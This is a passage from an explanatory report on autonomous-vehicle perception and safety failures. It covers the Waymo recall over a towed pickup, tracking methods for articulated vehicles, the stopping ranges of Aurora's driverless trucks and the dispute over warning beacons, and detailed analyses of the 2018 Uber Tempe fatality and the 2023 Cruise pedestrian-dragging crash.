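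An ordinary trailer straightens behind its truck on a straight road. If it is at an angle γ to the direction of travel, it turns back into line at a rate of

ω = v sin γ / L

where L is the distance from the hitch to the trailer's axle. With L at 4 m, a plausible figure for a pickup, and a starting angle of 20 degrees, the angle falls below 2 degrees within 10 m.

The pickup in Phoenix stayed at an angle because its front wheels were turned. Since it faced backwards, its front axle, the one that steers, was at the rear as it travelled. If those wheels are turned 20 degrees from the line of the body, they roll straight down the road when the body is at 20 degrees to it, and the pickup can continue that way indefinitely. The pickup moved straight ahead while its body pointed diagonally backwards across the road, so software that infers a vehicle's movement from its orientation would misjudge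 its direction of travel.

Waymo attributed the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles but did not say what path its software had predicted. The software may have treated the pickup as an independent vehicle moving along the line of its body. At 10 m/s and an angle of 20 degrees, that path would take the pickup 3.4 m to the left in one second and out of the Waymo car's lane. Or the software may have recognised that the pickup was being towed and predicted that it would swing into line behind the truck, also leaving the lane. The recall filing slightly supports the second explanation, because it emphasises that the pickup was persistently not tracking behind the truck.

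Either error could persist even though the software kept measuring the pickup's position correctly, because each new measurement would put the pickup back in the lane and the next prediction would move it out again. A tracker can consider more than one direction of travel, as in *Deconvolutional Networks for Point-Cloud Vehicle Detection and Tracking in Driving Scenarios* (2018), which tests whether a box is moving along its long axis or across it. Neither direction matches a pickup moving at 20 degrees to its own body. Developers could also let the tracker ignore the heading and estimate the direction of travel from successive positions, but the estimate would be noisier for every vehicle because small position errors produce large velocity errors.

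Waymo called this towing arrangement exceptionally rare, which is plausible given that it had driven over 10 million driverless miles by then. However, two collisions with the same pickup suggest that the software was likely to fail whenever it encountered this arrangement. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistakes, and Waymo mentions no warning to the rest of the fleet between the two collisions in its accounts.

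The recall covered 444 vehicles. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024, a month before it filed the recall. Neither Waymo nor Cruise has described how its new software represents vehicles that bend or travel backwards, and the public evidence that the fixes work comes from the companies' own testing.

### Boxes with a joint

A more general remedy is to represent the vehicle as two rectangles that share a pivot. Bosse and colleagues patented a method that estimates how likely each sensor point is to belong to each rectangle, adjusts the rectangles to fit, and repeats both steps. *Tracking articulated objects* (Sheng, Das and colleagues, 2022), a second Zoox patent, extends this to tracking over time. Its method predicts each part's movement separately, then corrects the result using new measurements and the rules that the parts share a pivot and that one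 tows the other. The usual towing rule assumes that the wheels line up with the body, so it would have been wrong for the pickup in Phoenix.

The Aurora team compared four ways of tracking a truck. The table gives each method's errors as a ratio to those of two separate boxes, so a value below 1 means smaller errors than with two boxes.

| Method | Turning trailer: location | Turning trailer: orientation | Hidden tractor: speed | Hidden tractor: acceleration |
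|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3.74 | 6.62 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Two separate boxes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full jointed model | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| Two boxes with "phantom" measurements | 0.96 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The full jointed model located turning trailers best. But when a trailer hid most of its tractor, as the rear of the bus hid the front in San Francisco, it estimated the tractor's speed less accurately than a model that used two unconnected boxes. Xu and colleagues found the jointed model's many settings hard to tune. Their method calculates the hidden part's motion from the visible part's motion and adds the result to the tracker as an extra measurement with less weight. This would have addressed the apparent fault in Cruise's software, because a slowing rear section would have lowered the estimated speed of the front.

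The phantom method cut the speed error for hidden tractors by 19%, but it estimated orientation less accurately than separate boxes did. The full model took about 50% longer to compute than phantom updates on both parts. Because the published errors are relative, they do not show whether any of the methods is accurate enough for driving.

Research on articulated vehicles has mostly dealt with a truck's own trailer. *Mind the Hitch* (2026), for example, estimates the changing angle between cameras on a tractor and cameras on its trailer so that the truck can locate other vehicles accurately. The method, which was tested in a simulator, does not predict where another vehicle's trailer will go.

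### Grids of filled space

An occupancy grid replaces boxes with small cells that divide the space around the car. The software estimates which cells are filled without first having to decide what fills them. *Scene as Occupancy* (Tong, 2023) uses cells measuring 0.25 to 0.5 m. Newer versions also estimate flow, meaning how the contents of each cell are moving. The grid can then show a turning trailer moving in a different direction and at a different speed from its tractor, and it would show the pickup in Phoenix as a group of filled cells moving straight down the lane.

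This approach also avoids a weakness that Waabi's *Re-thinking perception and motion forecasting for next generation autonomy* describes. When software detects, tracks and predicts in separate steps, an object that scores below the detection threshold is missing from every later step. A grid can instead keep a low probability that a cell is filled. The planning software still needs a rule for how high that probability must be before the car brakes, so the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms remains.

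Hidden vehicles are harder to represent in a grid because sensors return no points from the cells behind the visible surface. *Occupancy Flow Fields for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2022), from Waymo, describes a method meant to predict both visible traffic and road users that may emerge from hidden areas.

Waymo published the method 21 months before the Phoenix collisions but has not said whether the cars involved used it. An occupancy grid can also inherit errors from bounding boxes. *Flow-guided Motion Prediction with Semantics and Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2024) notes that Waymo's public occupancy prediction challenge supplied already tracked road users as input, and that most motion prediction research still relied on detecting and tracking objects.

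Training data are another obstacle, because someone has to label the movement of the filled space as well as its position. *SelfOccFlow* (2026) calls such labels complex and expensive to obtain, and presents a way to learn shape and movement without them. *SelectOccFlow* (2026) shows example scenes from OpenOcc, a public test set, in which its predicted movement matched the labels more closely than that of two earlier methods, including for slow and nearly stationary objects. A few example scenes can't show how the method would handle a pickup towed at an angle.

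Grids also require a lot of computation. A space 100 m long, 100 m wide and 8 m high contains 640,000 cells if each is 0.5 m across, and over 5 million if each is 0.25 m across. Developers therefore limit the grid to a fixed space around the car. A grid that extends 50 m in each direction is ample for the low speeds at which these three cars crashed, but much too short for 69 mph, from which a car needs 83 m to stop.

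## Driverless heavy trucks: seeing far enough ahead to stop

An automated heavy truck's software has to recognise a hazard about twice as far away as a car's software does at the same speed, because a loaded truck brakes about half as hard. The truck's sensors are also mounted on a moving cab, and the trailer blocks their view behind. Aurora is the main example of a company trying to operate such trucks commercially. Its Level 4 trucks began hauling freight on Texas highways in April 2025.

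### The range a loaded truck needs

A fully loaded truck travelling at 120 km/h (75 mph) needs more than 150 to 200 m to stop, according to *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), a paper that presents driving data recorded from a semi-truck. If the truck brakes for that whole distance, it slows at 2.8 to 3.7 m/s².

The table applies the usual stopping-distance formula at 65 mph (29.1 m/s). The truck's dry braking rate lies within that range. Its wet rate is an assumed value, reduced from the dry rate in the same proportion as a car's. The longer delay is also assumed and allows for the time a truck's air brakes take to act.

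| Vehicle and road | Delay | Braking rate | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, dry | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 15 m | 60 m | 75 m |
| Loaded truck, dry | 1 s | 3.5 m/s² | 29 m | 121 m | 150 m |
| Loaded truck, wet | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 29 m | 211 m | 240 m |

These distances start at the moment the software recognises the hazard. If the software takes another half-second to confirm the detection, the truck has to detect a stationary vehicle or a person standing in its lane at about 165 m on a dry road and 255 m on a wet one. The truck needs much less distance when the vehicle ahead is moving. If that vehicle is doing a steady 45 mph, the truck needs a gap of about 20 m to slow to the same speed on a dry road.

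A pedestrian walking towards the road is harder to deal with than one standing in it. A truck 150 m away will arrive in 5.2 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 7 m. To be able to stop, the truck would have to start braking while the person was still 7 m from its path, probably on the grass beyond the shoulder. On a wet road, it would have to start while the person was nearly 12 m from its path. Stopping for everyone that close to a highway would itself be hazardous, so slowing down or moving over a lane is usually the better response.

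At these ranges the sensors also capture little detail of a person. An adult 240 m away would be about 30 pixels tall and 9 wide in one of the 8-megapixel cameras on the *TruckDrive* truck. The researchers had to shrink camera images threefold for some models because of computing limits, which would leave the person about 10 pixels tall and 3 wide. Each of the truck's long-range lidars scans about 100 lines over 30 degrees. If the lines are evenly spaced, they are 1.3 m apart at 240 m, so one or two would hit the person.

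The truck needs 150 m to stop from 65 mph on the dry road, and roughly the same distance from about 50 mph on the wet one.

### What the cab and trailer do to the sensors

Engineers usually mount a truck's sensors high up. The truck that recorded TruckScenes, a public dataset from the Technical University of Munich and the truck maker MAN, has its main lidars 2.2 m above the road and three more on the cab roof at 3.2 m (Fent, Kuttenreich and colleagues, 2024, *MAN TruckScenes*). The height helps the sensors see over cars and puts them level with the side of a crossing trailer rather than the gap underneath. But the roof lidars have to tilt downwards to cover the blind area around the cab, and most public training data was recorded from the lower viewpoint of passenger cars.

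The cab also moves relative to the chassis. Braking tips it forward, and rough roads shake it. If the software does not correct for a forward tip of one degree, a point 240 m away appears to shift vertically by 4.2 m, enough for the software to confuse a car on the road with a sign above it. Fent and colleagues put motion sensors on both the cab and the chassis so that software could measure the difference. *TruckDrive* reports a check that its cameras were aligned to within 0.015 degrees, or 6 cm at 240 m.

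The trailer blocks the radar's view to the rear. Sensors on the trailer could restore that view, but tractors often change trailers, so an operator would have to equip every trailer it uses. Sensors on the sides of the cab have a view back along the trailer until it swings. When a 14.25 m trailer is at 10 degrees to the tractor, its rear end is 2.5 m to one side and blocks much of the view on that side.

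In *TruckV2X*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator to measure how many objects a trailer hides from the tractor's sensors. It typically hid up to 10 on straight roads and 20 to 30 in turns. The counts depend on how much traffic the simulator generated, so the increase is more informative than the totals. Trailers stay nearly in line with the tractor on a highway, so the problem is worst on the ramps, junctions and yards at either end of a trip. Data from roadside sensors could help, since in the simulation these sensors covered roughly half of the objects hidden from the truck.

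### What long-range detectors achieve

TruckScenes contains 747 scenes of about 20 seconds each, with labelled objects out to about 230 m. Unlike conventional automotive radars, its radars measure height as well as direction, so software has a better chance of telling a sign over the road from a trailer across it. But the official evaluation only covers objects up to 150 m away. By the estimate above, a truck at 65 mph on a dry road needs all of that distance to stop, so the benchmark barely tests detection at the ranges that matter most.

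*Horizon3D* (Bang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines cameras with this type of radar. The detector mostly places soft-edged ellipses where the camera or radar data suggest an object, and gathers more data around each one. This avoids the heavy computation of a grid over the whole area. It also reuses ellipses from earlier frames, shifted according to each object's estimated velocity.

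The table shows its scores on TruckScenes by distance. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

| Distance | Horizon3D | Best of three earlier camera-radar methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 36.5 | 28.8 |
| 25–50 m | 23.3 | 16.8 |
| 50–100 m | 17.0 | 11.7 |
| 100–150 m | 8.9 | 7.4 |

False alarms and errors in position or class also lower the score, so 8.9 does not mean that the detector misses 91% of objects. The average also gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Over all distances, a version of Horizon3D with a larger image network scored 44.3 for cars, 41.1 for trailers, 32.9 for trucks and 28.5 for pedestrians, but only 6.9 for buses and zero for animals, which rarely appear in the data. Trailers scored well here but came last in the older tracking results on nuScenes,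 though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

Bang and colleagues report that Horizon3D scored 2.7 on "other vehicles", compared with 8.6 for an earlier method, because a few ellipses cannot fully cover a long, continuous body. They also report that it missed traffic signs hanging over the road, which return little radar energy. A truck will not hit an overhead sign, but it may need the speed limit or lane closure shown on it. Missing part of a long vehicle is more dangerous because the software could treat the road under the undetected part as free.

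*TruckDrive* extends such tests beyond 150 m. Ghilotti and colleagues trained existing detectors on their own long-range data and report that scores for three-dimensional tasks fell by 31% to 99% beyond that distance. A camera-only detector did worst, falling from 35.5 within 50 m to 0.3 at 150 to 250 m. A detector using lidar and cameras fell from 32.3 within 50 m to 22.8 at 50 to 150 m, then barely changed, scoring 22.7 at 150 to 250 m. Lidar therefore appears much more useful than cameras alone for judging where a distant object is. On the task of finding objects in the camera image without locating them in space, the best model scored 43.2 at 150 to 250 m and 15.3 beyond 250 m, which is close to the range a truck needs on a wet road.

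These are research models, and their scores are little guide to how the software in Aurora's trucks performs. Single-frame scores also understate a vehicle's ability to detect an object as it approaches. A truck at 65 mph takes 3.4 seconds to go from 250 m to 150 m away from an object, and a system running at ten frames a second has 34 chances to detect it in that time. But a detector that does not recognise an unusual vehicle may miss it in all 34 frames.

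### Aurora's record and plans

Aurora's first driverless service ran between Dallas and Houston in daylight. Later software releases added night driving and a route to El Paso, and by early 2026 the trucks covered the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours, according to Jacobs (2026), in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. US rules limit a human driver to 11 hours of driving before a 10-hour rest. One customer also plans to use Aurora's trucks between Dallas and Laredo. Aurora says its latest software can handle the climates of the American South and Southwest, but Jacobs gives no limits for rain, fog or wind. Those limits matter because a wet road may add 90 m to the stopping distance.

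At that time Aurora had 30 trucks, 10 of which ran fully driverless. Many of the others carried a human observer because truck makers such as Paccar required one. The company reported more than 250,000 driverless miles and a perfect safety record, but it is unclear whether "perfect" means no crashes at all or none that its software caused. Even if there were no crashes at all, 250,000 miles would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one crash per 83,000 miles. Estimating how often the trucks would have a fatal crash would take far more driving.

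Other mileage figures need the same care. Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026) reports that Aurora told regulators 34 of its trucks had travelled over 500,000 miles between October 2025 and January 2026. That is twice the driverless miles the company had claimed since its launch, so people must have been driving or supervising for at least half of that distance.

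Aurora launched its second-generation trucks in July and planned to deploy trucks without observers later in 2026. It expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year and 30,000 by 2030, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026). Roush, which builds the trucks, was aiming for a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). At that rate, building 30,000 trucks would take 30 years, so the 2030 target depends on a large expansion in manufacturing.

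Kodiak, a competitor, is at an earlier stage. It had delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA over four years with a safety observer aboard, and said in October 2026 that its first IKEA runs with an empty cab were months away.

### The dispute over warning beacons

A driverless truck has nobody aboard to set out warning triangles when it breaks down. US rules require the driver of a stopped truck to place them within 10 minutes, generally one about 10 feet from the truck and others about 100 feet in front and behind. Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, to accept flashing beacons on the cab instead. FMCSA refused in December 2024, citing a lack of monitoring controls. Aurora sued, then dropped the case after the agency granted it a temporary waiver in 2025.

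On 7 October 2026 FMCSA granted a five-year exemption that lets any qualifying operator of Level 4 trucks use flashing amber beacons instead of warning triangles, provided it notifies the agency. The beacons must be visible from the front and rear and come on within five minutes of a stop, while the ordinary hazard lights keep working. Operators must report within five days any crash involving required beacon use and submit annual reports, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles with flashing beacons* (2026). These reports partly address the agency's earlier objection about monitoring.

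Beacons can start flashing before a driver would have finished placing warning triangles, and nobody has to walk along a highway shoulder to set them up. Aurora's *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025) compares them to the lights on emergency and construction vehicles. FMCSA argued that triangles can fall over and that drivers can misplace them or be too badly hurt to place them. The agency accepted that beacons might not work properly on a truck lying on its side, but said it had no data suggesting that they fail more often than triangles do, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026).

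That last argument is weak because little data existed. In the first three months of the waiver, Aurora's beacons were on for a total of nearly 10 hours. Aurora reported no faults, but that is too short a time to show how the beacons perform after serious crashes or electrical failures.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses and publishes Land Line, objects that beacons, unlike triangles, need power. The fault that stops a truck could also disable its beacons. OOIDA's members compete with driverless trucks, but the objection holds regardless. The Truck Safety Coalition said the technology was getting a "hall pass", according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

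Truck drivers also argued that triangles warn traffic before it reaches the stopped truck. On a straight road the benefit is modest, since each 100 feet of advance warning gives a driver at 65 mph about one extra second, and a bright beacon may be visible from much farther away. Triangles are more useful near curves and hills, which can hide a beacon on the cab until the truck itself comes into view. If a truck stops within 500 feet of a bend or crest that hides it, the driver must place a triangle 100 to 500 feet away in that direction, according to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026). A triangle at the full 500 feet (152 m) gives approaching drivers about the distance a loaded truck at 65 mph needs to stop on a dry road.

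## The pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 107 m away. At 44 mph, it could have stopped in about 21 m with full braking. The car did not brake because its software kept reclassifying her and never predicted that she would cross its path. The operator in the driver's seat was looking down instead of at the road.

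The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own lidar, radars, cameras and software. Uber was aiming for a Level 4 system, but the software was still in development, so an employee had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her duty was much like that of a driver using a Level 2 system.

### Second by second

The classes and predictions below come from the car's data, published in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the car's lane, which was the right-hand one. Her distances from that lane are estimates. They assume that she walked at a constant speed from where the radar first detected her to the middle of the lane, which gives 1.6 m/s.

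| Time before impact | Distance from the car's lane | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 7.1 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | 6.5 m | Unknown object (lidar) | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | 4.8 m | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | 4.3 m | Vehicle | Moves along the left lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 4.2–2.4 m | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between staying still and moving along the left lane |
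| 2.6 s | 2.2 m | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | 2.0 m | Bicycle | Moves along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 0.4 m | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | In the lane | Bicycle | Moves along the car's own lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. This would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds the plan was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. A later NTSB presentation (2022) puts the need for emergency braking slightly earlier, at 1.3 seconds. The software still predicted a bicycle travelling along the lane rather than a person crossing it, and it registered the emergency only because she was already in the way.

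The software then suppressed braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed by a few miles per hour before the impact only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The NTSB does not explain why the system kept changing its classification of Herzberg. One reason may be that a person walking beside a bicycle has the outline of neither an ordinary pedestrian nor a cyclist. The cameras may also have helped little at first, since Herzberg becomes visible in their recordings only about two seconds before impact. But the street was better lit than the recordings suggest. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car slowly could see a stand-in pedestrian from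 194 m away.

### How each change of class erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a "goal" based on its class. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as static. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

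A single position is not enough to calculate a velocity. Suppose the software is predicting how far Herzberg will be from the car's lane:

d(t) = d₀ − vt

Here d₀ is her present distance from the lane, v is her speed towards it and t is the time ahead. By the estimates in the table, she was 7.1 m from the lane at first detection and 2.2 m from it three seconds later, when 2.6 seconds remained. She had covered 4.9 m in 3 seconds, so v was 1.6 m/s. Over the next 2.6 seconds she would walk another 4.3 m, putting her 2.1 m inside the lane, near its middle and directly in front of the car.

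At that moment the software reclassified her as a bicycle and discarded all earlier measurements, including the 7.1 m one. It could not calculate v from the remaining 2.2 m measurement alone, so it set v to zero and predicted that she would still be 2.2 m outside the lane when the car arrived. A tenth of a second later it assigned the "bicycle" the goal of riding along the left lane, which changed her predicted movement along the road but left her predicted sideways speed at zero. Both times, the software found no conflict with the car's path.

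Losing the history does not fully explain the error. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian's assigned class stayed the same and the software had her recent positions. She moved about 1.6 m sideways in that second. Even if errors of 30 cm in the first and last positions had both reduced her apparent movement, she would have appeared to be crossing at about 1 m/s. The software still kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. The NTSB later said the system relied more on an object's class than on its previous positions to judge its direction of travel. If so, keeping the history would have helped only if the software had also given it more weight.

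The NTSB does not say why the system discarded the history. It may have done so because a change of class can mean that the tracker has confused two nearby objects, in which case the old velocity would belong to the wrong one. But position is a better test of this than class. If a "vehicle" disappears and a "bicycle" appears 16 cm away a tenth of a second later, they are almost certainly the same object.

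### No goal for crossing away from a crosswalk

A correct classification might not have been enough either, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet (116 m) away. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward* reports that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Some of the NTSB's wording supports this, but according to its detailed description, the software could identify such pedestrians and might predict from their observed speed that they would cross, as long as it classified them as pedestrians continuously. It could not make this prediction for Herzberg because it kept changing her classification.

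Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked. Its training course for operators used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash.

### Why the car held back from braking

Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, the same concern that leads developers to set a high detection threshold. They therefore programmed the car to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would take emergency braking, meaning a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a very abrupt application of the brakes. During this "action suppression", the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not alert her when the second began.

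This concern had some basis. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking. It accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable.

The rule for braking after the delay is harder to defend. The car braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it only sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The car therefore braked much less for a pedestrian whom the software recognised slightly too late than for one it recognised just in time.

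Besides the delay, Uber's limits on braking made it harder for the car to stop. When the software registered the emergency, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s² from that instant. The tyres and road could have provided about 9 m/s², but Uber allowed only 7. It also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and it had 1.2 seconds left before impact.

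Without the one-second delay but with the other limits unchanged, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph, according to a rough calculation that allows for the slight braking already under way. If the braking could also have built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. Either impact would have been less severe than the actual one, but still dangerous. An earlier prediction could have prevented the collision, because 2.5 seconds before impact the car was about 48 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m without exceeding any of Uber's limits.

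### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two companies' systems.

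Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking started 1.4 seconds before. In 17 cases, braking delayed the simulated car long enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about the 43 mph limit of its AEB for pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

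### The operator

The operator placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off, and her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about 6 seconds before impact, shortly before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds.

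The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It took into account the curve before the crash site, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane.

Uber banned phone use and had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

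Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second employee who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave this task to the driver, who used a simpler tablet. This let Uber run more cars with the same staff. Fortune (2019) notes that other developers, including Cruise, used two people per car. Besides taking notes, a colleague in the next seat could have spotted a hazard and might have discouraged the driver from watching a show.

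### Probable cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the board attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. The board also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine.

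Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber also changed the car's software and braking:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and used them in predicting its path.
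- It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer waited before emergency braking, and it braked hard even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash.
- Volvo's warning and AEB stayed on. Uber changed its radar frequency to prevent interference and agreed with Volvo which braking command would take priority.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that Uber had planned some changes before the crash, but does not identify them. After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its newer software and reported that the software classified Herzberg correctly from 88 m away, predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

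This shows that the car's sensors had collected enough data to prevent the crash. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because Uber ran the test itself and already knew what had gone wrong. Uber also reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms, but only at speeds up to 25 mph. False alarms may be more common at 45 mph, where the software has to judge objects from farther away.

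The NTSB asked NHTSA to require companies testing automated vehicles to submit safety reports, and to evaluate the reports. Submission was voluntary. Only 16 developers had submitted a report, while 62 held permits to test in California. The board also asked Arizona to review companies' safety plans before allowing tests.

### Supervision or software design

There is a case for calling the crash a failure of supervision. Uber was testing unfinished software that would make mistakes, and the operator was there to catch them. Herzberg was visible long enough for an attentive operator to react, and the operator broke a clear rule.

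In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the NTSB attributed the operator's inattention to an inevitable loss of vigilance after dozens of routine trips, yet named her as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. The board itself noted that people get worse at monitoring automation as its failures become rarer, and the operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But a loss of vigilance only partly explains her behaviour, because the show was already streaming when the car entered the public road.

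Brad Ideas' *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, written after the board's preliminary report, puts more weight on the failure of Uber's perception system. The final report strengthens this view by showing that much of the failure came from deliberate design choices. Road testing is meant to reveal unknown faults, but Uber's engineers had decided to discard tracking history, to assign no crossing goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and to withhold hard braking when a crash was unavoidable. Uber's other Volvo test cars ran the same software, so they too would have depended on the operator in a similar situation.

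An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and so would software that predicted Herzberg's path correctly. The operator was distracted and didn't correct the software's error, but Uber's design made a pedestrian's life depend on that correction. Uber arguably bears more of the responsibility because it controlled both the software and the supervision. It relied on the operator to make up for the software's limits, then removed the second person from the car and rarely checked whether the remaining operator was watching the road.

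## The pedestrian dragged by a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing 5th Street in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries. The car was running a Level 4 system with nobody aboard, so unlike the car in Tempe, it had no operator to correct the software.

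Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators. Much of the technical detail in Exponent's report is blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from both reports and disputed some of their conclusions.

### The two impacts

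The Nissan and the Cruise car had waited side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. After the light turned green, the woman started across the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table are relative to the Cruise car's impact.

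| Time | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | 5.5 mph | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 s | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 s | 15 mph | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | The Cruise software commands braking and steering |
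| 0 s | 18.6 mph | The Cruise car's front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 s | Slowing | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | 0 mph | It stops |
| 1.83 s | Rising, up to 7.7 mph | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 s | 0 mph | It stops for good |

The software correctly classified and tracked the woman from well before she reached the crosswalk. The car more than doubled its speed while she crossed its lane, because its prediction model correctly forecast that she would be clear before it arrived. Koopman argues that accelerating was still risky, and inconsistent with a California rule requiring drivers to slow down, or take other necessary action, for someone in a crosswalk.

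The extra speed mattered later. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have been about 13 m from the pedestrian when she landed if it had stayed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane. It could then have stopped in less than 6 m, even with a half-second delay.

About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software was predicting paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It checked each path against the Cruise car's own path, but did not account for a possible collision between the Nissan and the woman. The Cruise car moved slightly to the right within its lane and continued to accelerate.

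The Nissan hit the woman and carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds. Within a second of that impact, the Cruise software was tracking her only intermittently, presumably because a person tumbling over a car looks little like the pedestrians in training data. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

The car braked because its software still detected occupied space ahead, which served as a fallback. But the braking command came about half a second after the pedestrian had landed in the lane, and the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before hitting her.

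### Whether a driver could have stopped in time

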